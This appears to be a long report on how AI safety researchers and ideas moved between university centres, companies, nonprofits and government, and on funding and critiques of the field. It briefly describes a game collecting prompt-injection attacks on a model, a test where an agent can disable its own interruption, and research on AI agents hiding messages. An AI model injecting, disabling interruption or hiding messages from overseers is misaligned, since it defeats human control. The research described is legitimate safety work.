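|---|---|---|---|
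| Jan Leike | Oxford, six-month fellowship in 2016 | Google DeepMind; OpenAI in 2021; Anthropic in May 2024 | Co-leader of alignment science at Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | Oxford, research fellow | OpenAI in 2018; left in October 2024 | Head of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies |
| Allan Dafoe | Oxford, head of the governance team from 2017 | Google DeepMind in 2021 | Director of frontier safety and governance there |
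| Jade Leung | Oxford, member of the governance team | OpenAI; British government in 2023 | Chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Rohin Shah | Berkeley, doctorate 2014–2020 | Google DeepMind | Same |
| Michael Dennis | Berkeley, doctorate 2016–2023 | Google DeepMind | Same |
| Sam Toyer | Berkeley, doctorate 2018–2024 | OpenAI | Model safety team there |
| Olivia Watkins | Berkeley, doctorate 2019–2024 | OpenAI | Same |
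| Anca Dragan | Berkeley, founding investigator | Google DeepMind in 2024 | Head of AI safety and alignment there, and Berkeley professor |
| Josh Engels | MIT, doctoral student with Tegmark | Google DeepMind | METR, since September 2026 |

The last column is more reliable for some people than for others. Shah published work from Google DeepMind in July 2026, but the entries for Dennis, Toyer and Watkins come from CHAI's alumni list, which is out of date in places.

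Leike's stay at Oxford was the shortest. Wikipedia's *Jan Leike* describes it as a six-month postdoctoral fellowship after a doctorate in Australia. He stayed in contact with the institute. Sandberg's history includes a photograph of him at an AI safety discussion there in January 2018, when he already worked at DeepMind, and cites a 2021 paper on research ethics that he wrote with Dafoe and others. According to MATS's *Jan Leike*, he co-leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. That may have changed, because Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) describes Evan Hubinger as the alignment science lead.

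Dragan kept her Berkeley professorship, and her laboratory there won a new grant in 2025. Wes Gurnee, who had worked with Tegmark to look for maps of place and time inside language models, joined Anthropic. In 2025 he and his colleagues there worked out how a Claude model counts the characters in a line of text so that it can start a new line at the right point.

### Government posts

In 2021, as Sandberg records, Leung and ten others wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could withstand extreme risks. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce, which recruited Leung from OpenAI that October. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

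David Krueger, then at Cambridge, helped the taskforce plan its first research. Several junior researchers from the Oxford institute advised on technology policy during secondments to government, a much smaller commitment than Leung's because a seconded researcher normally keeps the university job.

The British institute can offer some of what draws people to companies. In late 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. It has advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, well above what a university pays most researchers. But it does not train frontier models, and it can test unreleased ones only when a company gives it access.

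### Why people left

Computing power and access to models matter most for experimental work. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, more than any university could have offered.

The promise proved weaker than it sounded. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he complained publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* reports that he joined the competitor to work on similar problems, including how people can oversee systems whose work is hard to check. He did not return to a university, which suggests that, despite his frustrations at OpenAI, he still thought a company could offer him more than a university department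 could.

Some of the evidence is available only to insiders. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended behaviour by Claude in tests and in the company's internal use. A professor could repeat some of the tests on a released model, but could not watch the company's staff using an unreleased one.

AI companies paid much more than the centres. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2016 and had to disclose what it paid its leading staff. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor and member of Russell's centre, took leave to work there from June of that year and earned $425,000 by the end of December. A postdoctoral researcher at Oxford earned roughly £32,000 to £40,000 a year in 2018. Abbeel was already a leading roboticist, so the comparison exaggerates the gap for a new graduate. The Oxford institute could not have used donations to narrow the gap, because it had to use the university's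 pay scales.

Oxford's hiring freeze is a much better explanation for the departures of 2021 than for the earlier ones. Leike had gone by early 2017, and Brundage left in 2018, the year the institute won its largest award. Dafoe went to DeepMind in 2021, the year his team left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions. He might have left even under a more helpful faculty, since DeepMind could offer him influence over a company's decisions and Oxford could not.

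### Comparison with other AI graduates

AI researchers in general have been moving to industry for years. According to Stanford's 2024 AI Index, about 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2011 and 42% into academia. By 2022 the shares were 71% and 20%.

Of the 15 former doctoral students on CHAI's alumni list, seven (47%) work at companies of any kind, five (33%) work at nonprofits and three (20%) are professors. So the Berkeley center seems to have sent a smaller share of its doctoral students to companies than AI departments usually do, and nonprofits account for the difference.

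This comparison is rough because the national figures are for first jobs, while CHAI mostly lists later ones, and because with only 15 people, one move changes a share by almost seven percentage points. Still, it is evidence against the idea that an interest in safety made Berkeley's students unusually likely to join companies. Most of them would probably have had good offers from industry whatever they had studied.

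### Learning from human feedback

People who credit Oxford with influencing today's AI most often cite Leike's career. Asterisk is careful to say that he helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chatbots, "after a period at FHI". Leike says on his page, *About me*, that he prototyped it at DeepMind.

That work appeared in June 2017 in a paper by Paul Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted to train a program to do things that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network then learned to give each moment a reward that would explain those choices. If R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the total rewards that it gives to clips A and B, the predicted chance that the person prefers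 A is

P(A) = e<sup>R<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>R<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>R<sub>B</sub></sup>)

With totals of 2 and 1, the chance is about 73%. If the person chooses B, training lowers A's total and raises B's. Meanwhile, the robot practises whatever currently earns the most reward, producing new clips for the person to judge. It learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

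The Oxford institute was also working on human feedback. Sandberg lists two papers from 2017, one from January on how a person could guide any learning program, and *Trial without Error*, from July. Leike did not co-write either, and their methods differ from his. In *Trial without Error*, a person blocks dangerous actions and the program already has a reward from the game, whereas in the DeepMind and OpenAI work the reward itself comes from people's choices.

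Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas had already used the basic idea almost a decade before 2017, training programs on people's live reactions. Leike spent half a year at Oxford among people who took the control of advanced AI seriously. This may well have influenced what he chose to work on, but there is no good evidence that he got the method there.

OpenAI's researchers had helped to develop the method and published experiments with it on language models in 2019 and 2020, before Leike joined in 2021. Leike then worked on InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

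### Ideas that did begin at a centre

Oxford has a better claim to safe interruption, because Armstrong helped write the original 2016 paper while he worked there. In 2017 Leike, Orseau and others at DeepMind included it in a set of eight small test worlds. In one, a program must walk down a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being stopped, but it can first press a button that disables the interruption. A program that presses the button fails the safety test, even if it earns more reward. The idea reached DeepMind through Orseau, who already worked there, so nobody needed to leave Oxford. TruthfulQA also spread without its Oxford authors, because anyone could download the questions.

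Brundage's move is harder to interpret because OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei had helped write the report he led at Oxford, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It suggested in early 2018 that AI researchers should sometimes publish less. Brundage then joined OpenAI and worked on its staged release of GPT-2, which put that suggestion into practice.

Dennis took a technical idea from Berkeley to Google DeepMind. It is called unsupervised environment design, and it automatically builds training problems that suit a learner's current ability. Dennis, Russell and their colleagues introduced a version in 2020 with three programs. One designs mazes, and the other two try to solve them. The designer's reward is the gap between the solvers' scores:

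regret = score of the second solver − score of the first solver

Suppose the second solver scores 0.9 in a maze and the first scores 0.2. The designer gets a reward of 0.7, and the maze requires something the first solver still needs to learn. The designer gets no reward if the maze is impossible or if both solvers find it easy, because their scores are the same. The designer therefore has to find mazes that are difficult but possible, and these get harder as the first solver improves.

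CHAI presents this as a way to get better assurances about how AI systems will behave in environments they were not trained in. It is also a good way to make agents more capable. At Google DeepMind, Dennis has worked on Genie, a series of models that generate playable worlds, in which the company hopes to train agents.

In 2023, Toyer and Watkins, with Russell and others, released an online game in which players wrote instructions to protect a pretend bank account, and other players tried to trick a language model into opening it. They collected over 126,000 attacks. Companies now face this problem every day. The same kind of trick can be hidden in the text of a web page that an AI agent reads for a user.

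### The case for working at companies

The main argument for moving is that companies decide how deployed systems behave. Anthropic's alignment team creates methods and data for training Claude and tests the results. A university group can publish a better method but has to hope that a company will use it.

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025, taking a job with more direct influence on a product than most academic posts offer. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he describes the job as helping to design Claude's character and "constitution", the document that sets out how the model should behave.

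InstructGPT is the best evidence for this side, because a method its inventors developed partly for safety changed how a product behaved within five years. But learning from feedback also made language models much more pleasant to use, and so more valuable to sell. Russell wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT's release had started "a competitive sprint" to build more capable models. Safety researchers who improve a product can speed up the race that worries them, though OpenAI would probably have found some way to make its models follow instructions without Leike.

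### Conflicts of interest and public resignations

Critics reply that staff cannot judge their employer freely. Many own shares in it, and staff need its permission to publish. Even Carlsmith's essay about whether people like him should work at AI companies went to the communications staff at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic before it appeared, though he says he was speaking only for himself.

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the shares of departing staff who would not agree to avoid criticising the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public and said it had never taken back anyone's shares, but the threat could still have kept people quiet.

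William Saunders, who co-wrote *Trial without Error*, worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years and resigned in February 2024. That September he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about highly capable AI on its own. Brundage left OpenAI the next month, saying that he wanted more freedom to publish and thought he would be less biased outside the company.

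A larger public argument began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned. He left because he feared that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the risk then surged, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026). He also gave up his Anthropic shares, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Stanciuc reports that Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

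Hubinger's reply shows that at least one senior employee could agree with severe criticism in public. It is less clear whether a junior employee could, or whether Hubinger's agreement changed anything Anthropic did. Resignations are also a biased sample of opinion inside the companies, because employees who are content rarely say so publicly.

Engels left Google DeepMind days after Coxon's resignation, and Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team, left Anthropic. Both joined METR, where they plan to investigate cases in which AI systems stray from people's instructions or intentions. They called on companies to be more open about such incidents. International Business Times describes METR as independent, but METR cannot investigate an incident inside a company unless someone there shares the details.

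### What universities lose

How much teaching a university loses depends on who leaves. A new graduate who joins a company might never have become a professor, because few such posts exist. Dafoe's departure was a greater loss to Oxford, since he had built and led its largest team in the field. Part-time arrangements like Dragan's keep a supervisor at the university for at least some of the week, though students then learn about AI safety from someone who also works for a company that sells AI. That does not make the teaching bad, but students should know about it.

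Independent criticism seems to have survived better than university teaching, because people who leave companies can go to nonprofits or government instead. Lawrence Chan, a doctoral student of Russell and Dragan, went to METR in 2023. Brundage, Engels and Benton chose nonprofits, and Leung chose government. Abbeel returned to Berkeley from OpenAI in 2017, but he co-founded a robotics company the same year, and Amazon hired him from it in 2024.

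## Whether donors and movement ties weakened the centres' academic standing

Researchers at university centres, like those at AI companies, may hesitate to criticise their funders. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the Berkeley centre's listed donations. By July 2022 it had also given the Oxford institute over $20 million, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. Many of the people giving and receiving these grants were effective altruists. Critics argue that this narrowed the questions researchers asked and let them avoid outside review. Others object to the ideas themselves, which they trace to transhumanism and eugenics.

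### "Democratising Risk"

The best-known complaint about donors came from Carla Cremer, formerly of the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who published *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer described their subject as a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs".

Cremer and Kemp argued that the field lacked a rigorous method and that one outlook dominated it. They called this outlook the "techno-utopian approach", a mix of transhumanism, longtermism and utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing). It affects what counts as a risk: if humanity's potential lies in advanced technology, a lasting world without industry would be an existential catastrophe even if people there were content. Cremer and Kemp argued that someone who cares more about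 virtue, freedom or equality need not agree, and that the field had built a moral judgement into what looked like a scientific category.

Cremer and Kemp also thought the approach could make the world more dangerous. They asked why speeding up protective technologies and slowing down harmful ones, as its supporters wanted, would work better than banning the harmful ones.

The published paper was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they expected them to be sceptical. They say they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some senior scholars told them that the field already welcomed criticism and then tried to stop them publishing, largely for fear of offending donors. Cremer and Kemp admitted that they didn't know whether the fear was justified.

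Several donors replied publicly. William MacAskill offered to fund more criticism, and another grantmaker promised that the paper "wouldn't count as a black mark". A third wrote that whoever had warned the pair did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

Other readers criticised the paper itself. One said it covered too many subjects, asserted its case without arguing for it, and ignored the standard defence of slowing some technologies and speeding up others. This reader also thought a future without industry would be abhorrent, because almost half of all children would die. A defender answered that Cremer and Kemp did not have to prove the approach wrong to show that a field should not depend on it.

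Cremer wanted effective altruists to break up the large funders, protect whistleblowers and make funding decisions transparent. *How democratic is effective altruism really* quotes her later complaint that they had left 253 comments on her paper and adopted none of her suggestions.

### Did donors choose the questions?

The grant terms suggest that donors chose subjects and people more often than specific questions. Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $1,450,016 for a four-year project by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan on how robots go wrong when their objectives are badly specified, but let them change focus during the project. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) lists topics that the center "may focus on". The large Oxford award of 2018 was for AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the study of what most affects humanity's long-term future, which left researchers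 plenty of room to choose their questions.

Some researchers funded by the donors also argued against the donors' views. While David Thorstad was at the Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, he argued in a 2022 working paper that if every century is very dangerous, surviving this one is worth less than longtermists suppose. Kemp stayed at Cambridge and published a widely discussed paper on catastrophic climate change the same year.

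These cases don't show what other people decided not to write. A donor who picks researchers with similar beliefs doesn't need to tell them what to conclude, and someone on a two-year contract may not want to find out whether a promise to tolerate dissent will be kept. The complaint is therefore fairly strong for junior staff at Oxford and Berkeley, but weaker for Cambridge's Leverhulme centre, whose main donor did not come from effective altruism.

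The complaint about method needs a separate answer, because Oxford researchers had been working on method for years. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind it. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose physicists calculate that a particle collider has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. If one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in ten thousand, then the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk.

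The formula gives people a good reason to distrust a tiny probability, but it doesn't help them produce a large one, such as Ord's one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp's objection therefore still applies to the figures the public is most likely to have heard.

### Sam Bankman-Fried's money

Cremer and Kemp had also warned against relying on technology billionaires. Two months later Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund. The fund aimed to spend up to $1 billion in 2022, according to Howcroft's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023).

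By June the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI. It gave Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, $1.5 million for alignment theory. It promised AI Impacts up to $250,000 to repeat the survey of AI experts that Katja Grace had run with Oxford researchers. It also put $100,000 into a prize for criticism of effective altruism.

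Staff in Oxford had high hopes. Asterisk describes a "delirious summer" in which people from Trajan House, including the institute's staff, kept flying to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based. Ord was apparently one of the few who were reluctant. Oxford had frozen the institute's fundraising two years earlier, so the institute might have struggled to accept a grant anyway.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. MalaysiaNow (2023) reported a Reuters count of at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of over $100,000 each, and more than $13 million in total for university projects. One of them, a Cambridge doctoral student named Kettnaker, had started a four-year course in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 grant, and dropped out when the money fell through. Other researchers tried to repay their grants before they could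 be ordered to.

Universities with no special interest in existential risk had also taken FTX money. Stanford agreed to return gifts alleged to total $5.5 million (Pollard and Randles, 2023, *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*).

None of the five groups was among these recipients. The collapse hurt the Oxford institute's reputation by association and ended its hopes of a generous new donor. But the institute had been shrinking since 2020, so the lost money explains little of its closure.

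### A field with its own forums

Bankman-Fried's fund was also the starting point for *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), the most detailed study of how the AI safety community produces its ideas. Shazeda Ahmed, who did the research with colleagues while at Princeton, said in the Overthink episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they looked at the fund first to find out who was doing AI safety work.

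Ahmed and four colleagues studied what holds the community together by examining its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true.

In this account, the activities that recruit people also shape what they believe. For example, a computer science student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence* and find a forum. The student might then take a job building language models and read the forum's research on making those models safer. As members move into companies, universities and policy groups, they bring the community's assumptions with them.

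*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study to warn about a "monoculture" that relies heavily on trust and reputation. The paper proposes that researchers share their materials publicly and make their claims easy for outsiders to check.

The study describes one community in depth and deliberately leaves out parallel ones, such as AI ethics researchers. It therefore can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, such as particle physics and medieval history, which also have jargon, close networks and a short list of books that everyone has read.

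The evidence about publishing is better. David Krueger, formerly of Cambridge, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided ordinary machine learning conferences. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write conference papers, and were too busy. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.) Many of them post instead on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people whom existing members trust, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in.

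When the FTX Future Fund opened applications to everyone, it hoped to attract technology entrepreneurs who had read *The Precipice*, but most of the applications it liked still came from effective altruists or people already in the field.

Insularity can lead to bad research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering old methods. In 2025 other researchers compared studies of AI "scheming" with work in the 1970s on teaching apes language, when enthusiasts read too much into the animals' behaviour. According to Longterm Wiki, some safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named insularity when asked about their community's mistakes.

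Defenders of the forums say that outside review is too slow, which is a fair point about reporting what a new model does but doesn't justify skipping it for a philosophical argument that hasn't changed since 2012. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

The criticism that donors and movement ties weakened academic standing applies more to the nonprofits than to the university centres. Russell's students submitted their papers to reviewers who had no reason to favour them. Oxford is a mixed case, since its researchers published in ordinary journals and conferences but Bostrom pressed them less and less to do so.

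### The argument from eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, who found Bostrom's 1996 email, have a more basic objection. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they wanted to know why so many people in AI are trying to build artificial general intelligence at all.

Gebru and Torres argue in their 2024 paper that nobody can test whether a general intelligence is safe, because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do. By contrast, engineers can test a system with a specific job against a standard for that job. In the paper's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres ask why building a general intelligence is still an "unquestioned goal".

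Gebru and Torres argue that the goal of building artificial general intelligence comes from seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) describes two waves of eugenics. The first tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and the second looked to genetic engineering and other new technology. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading British eugenicist.

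Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicist attitudes such as racism and ableism survive in these movements. They say this leads to AI that harms marginalised people and concentrates power, while its builders talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity". They do not say that everyone in AI holds these beliefs, and Globaia, which has turned their paper into a data file, notes that many people working on AI may be unaware of the connection.

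The history describes Oxford well. The paper lists the Future of Humanity Institute under transhumanism, the institute's first large project was on human enhancement, and both Bostrom and Sandberg had been on the Extropians' mailing list. The history describes the other groups less well, since Russell's research grew out of his own work on inverse reinforcement learning, and Stephen Cave at Cambridge published a critique of the link between intelligence and eugenics.

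Transhumanists usually reply that they want individuals and families to choose enhancements freely, whereas eugenicists used state power. This is only a partial answer, because eugenicists in Britain and America also tried to persuade families to choose the "right" partners.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing form of transhumanism, replied differently in 2023. They said the acronym lumps together people with opposing politics and treats them as a single conspiracy.

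An idea's origin also doesn't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were eugenicists, yet researchers of every political view still use correlations. The history is a good reason to examine which lives count in a theory, but it can't show whether a machine would resist being switched off.

The two sides agree more than they appear to about what to build. Gebru and Torres recommend systems with well-defined tasks. Eric Drexler, who worked for years at Bostrom's institute, recommended much the same in 2019.

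### Signs of academic acceptance

All five groups passed some of the tests that universities normally use. The table gives examples of each.

| Group | Selective journals and conferences | Competitive grants | Governments and parliaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford institute | Safe interruption at UAI (2016), TruthfulQA at ACL (2022) | €2 million from the European Research Council | Bostrom briefed a UN committee in 2015; staff spoke to the British parliament |
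| Cambridge centres | Ability scales in *Nature* (2026) | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust; a UK Research and Innovation fellowship | Helped to set up a parliamentary group on future generations |
| Berkeley center | NeurIPS, IJCAI and ICML | Awards from DARPA; a workshop funded by the National Science Foundation | Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 |
| Tegmark's group, MIT | *Science Advances* (2020), NeurIPS (2022), ICML (2025) | Part of a National Science Foundation institute on AI and physics | Tegmark attended a US Senate forum in 2023, as head of the Future of Life Institute |

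The Berkeley centre has the strongest record among specialists. IJCAI, one of the main AI conferences, gave Russell its award for research excellence in 2022, though the award recognised his whole career. The Cambridge centres initially drew considerable prestige from Rees, who had been president of the Royal Society before he helped to found one of them. A paper by Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later shared a conference prize.

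Oxford's institute had its greatest success with politicians. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in a 2021 speech to the UN General Assembly. This seems to have done little for the institute's standing in its own faculty. An Oxford academic from another department told Asterisk that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it".

### Why attitudes changed after 2023

Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic". Applications to the MATS mentoring programme rose about twentyfold in three years.

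Progress in AI explains the timing better than anything the centres did. Berkeley had been publishing at leading conferences since 2016 without causing such a change. Ahmed says many sceptics on the edges of the community became worried when they saw ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, began warning of extinction, and both said the speed of recent progress had changed their minds. Oxford closed its institute in April 2024, when interest in the subject was growing quickly.

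People from far beyond the five groups took up the subject. The AI Security Institute says Britain's Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60 of them. The winners include established Stanford professors such as Ben Van Roy, Ramesh Johari and John Duchi, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Five centres could not have trained so many applicants, though they had given them problems to work on and a vocabulary for discussing them.

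Even competitive grants are not entirely independent evidence of acceptance, because although reviewers chose between proposals, private donors helped to decide that there would be a competition. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the National Science Foundation's safety programme, which Ahmed sees as an example of the movement's donors working through a traditional institution.

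Universities have accepted some parts of the subject much more readily than others. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers published from 2020 to 2025, 97.1% of them at machine learning and language-processing venues. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training made up 72% of the papers. Catastrophic risk, the main subject of the five books, was almost absent. Some of the researchers may have had it in mind without mentioning it, but reviewers could accept a paper on interpretability without taking a view on human extinction. The count also leaves out the forums, which *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) calls central to the debate in some communities.

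Only about 1% of the safety papers studied people, and the three ethics venues in the sample published 63 of them. Russell has tried to bring the safety and ethics fields together through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he helped found. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) valued the association's meetings but felt they still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

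## Why alignment research lasted in some departments and not in others

Reviewers at machine learning conferences accept papers on interpretability far more readily than papers on human extinction. This might explain why alignment research survived in Berkeley's computer science department while Oxford closed the institute in its philosophy faculty. But the two groups also differed in their leaders, their authority to train and hire people, and their access to computing power.

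In the comparison below, alignment research has lasted at a university if professors there still work on it in late 2026 and supervise doctoral students in it. This is a narrow test, because the Oxford institute never meant to keep every subject it started. Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse because its staff took up neglected topics, showed that progress was possible and then let others take over. For example, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's research on which jobs machines might automate began in a programme linked to the institute and continued in a separate Oxford programme.

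### Five explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A senior professor with a permanent post protects the research | It lasts while that person stays, in any discipline |
| The problems suit the discipline's methods and journals | Technical work lasts in computer science, and philosophical work in philosophy |
| The researchers control doctoral places and permanent posts | It can survive a leader's departure, because others can train and hire successors |
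| The group has computing power and AI companies nearby | It lasts longest in places with both |
| Donors choose to support it | It ends when they stop paying, and groups with the same donor have similar fates |

Fit with a discipline matters more than usual in alignment research because no peer-reviewed conference covers AI safety alone (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, 2026). Researchers therefore have to satisfy reviewers from an older field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) adds that a field's boundaries affect whom people treat as an expert, especially once journals, funders and departments adopt those boundaries.

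### Groups without a book author

Jacob Steinhardt works at Berkeley, as Russell does. SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025) lists him as an associate professor of statistics and computer science. He runs a research group there and is also chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that builds public tools for understanding AI systems, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*. His group shows that alignment research at Berkeley does not depend entirely on Russell or on a popular book.

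Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, a nonprofit AI institute in Montreal with close ties to the city's universities, long before he made safety his main concern. In an open letter to other researchers, Bengio (2026) admits that he used to play down colleagues' warnings so that he could keep doing work he loved. He says he could no longer play them down after ChatGPT's release. He now urges researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs.

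Bengio's largest safety project is LawZero, a nonprofit that he developed at Mila and launched in June 2025. It aims to build AI that has no goals of its own and can supervise systems that do. LawZero lists Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute among its early donors. LawZero (2026) reports that Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September 2026. That is roughly ten times the largest award to Bostrom's institute. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

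LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). Few academic departments could absorb a project that size. Like Steinhardt, Bengio kept his academic ties and built the larger organisation outside the university.

At Oxford, alignment research continued after the Future of Humanity Institute closed. Joar Skalse, whose doctorate the institute helped to fund, worked with Alessandro Abate in the computer science department. In 2023 they published a mathematical study of how wrong a model of human behaviour can be before inverse reinforcement learning infers the wrong preferences. In 2025 Yarin Gal, another Oxford computer scientist, and his colleagues removed text about biological threats from a language model's training data, which made it much harder to teach the model that material later.

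Oxford's engineers have worked on related problems. In 2024, Philip Torr, Christian Schroeder de Witt and their colleagues studied whether AI agents could hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. Policy research has also continued at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose publications include a November 2026 report on what interpretability can do for safety.

The Alignment Research Group at New York University (NYU) is a good test of what happens when a leader leaves. It studies the long-term risks of capable AI through experiments on language models. NYU (2026) still lists Sam Bowman as one of the group's three leaders, along with He He and Mengye Ren, but Bowman says he led it only from 2022 to 2024 and is now on long-term leave at Anthropic. Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* also quotes him referring to the time "when I was active at NYU".

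He He and Ren, both assistant professors, probably do most of the work of running the group, which has carried on without its most senior member. He He's page, *PhD students*, lists three postdoctoral researchers who became assistant professors, including Shi Feng, whom Bowman also supervised. Three doctoral graduates went to Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Not all of them worked on alignment, but the list shows that the department can train future professors as well as company researchers.

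### Philosophers working on AI safety

Philosophers have also taken up the subject since Bostrom's institute began. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety paid a group of them, including J. Dmitri Gallow, to work on it for several months. *Philosophical Studies*, a respected journal, later published a special issue on AI safety. Atoosa Kasirzadeh has a joint post in philosophy and software at Carnegie Mellon University.

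Seth Lazar built one of the larger groups, the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, at the Australian National University. Of the 13 core team members on the lab's page, 11 list philosophy as a discipline and five are doctoral students. Thorstad is an affiliate, and Gallow is a former member.

Some of the lab's research tests whether language models can reason about ethics. In a 2026 paper, Lazar and two colleagues argue that such tests should check a model's reasons as well as its verdicts. If a model tells someone not to read a friend's diary because it would probably be boring, the advice is right, but the reason suggests that the model might approve of reading a more exciting diary.

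Lazar's position at his university was very secure. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he headed its School of Philosophy from 2017 to 2019 and became a full professor there in 2020. He has nevertheless moved to Johns Hopkins University, where he belongs to the School of Government and Policy rather than a philosophy department (Johns Hopkins University's *Seth Lazar*). The lab's website dates its move to January 2025, but the practical move seems to have come later, since Southwood (2026), in *Thursday Seminar, June 11th*, invited colleagues to a farewell event in June 2026.

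Southwood called him a valued member of the school and described his new job as an exciting position, so his departure does not show that the Australian philosophers rejected his work. Unlike Bostrom's institute, the lab could move with its leader to a new host institution, but the Australian school still lost the person around whom the research had grown.

### The cases compared

The table includes Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, although it worked on many subjects besides AI. Many of the entries are judgements, especially those marked "partly". "Safety donors" means Open Philanthropy and other funders of work on AI risk.

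| Group and host | Senior insider | Suits the discipline | Doctoral students and permanent posts | Computing power or companies | Safety donors | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
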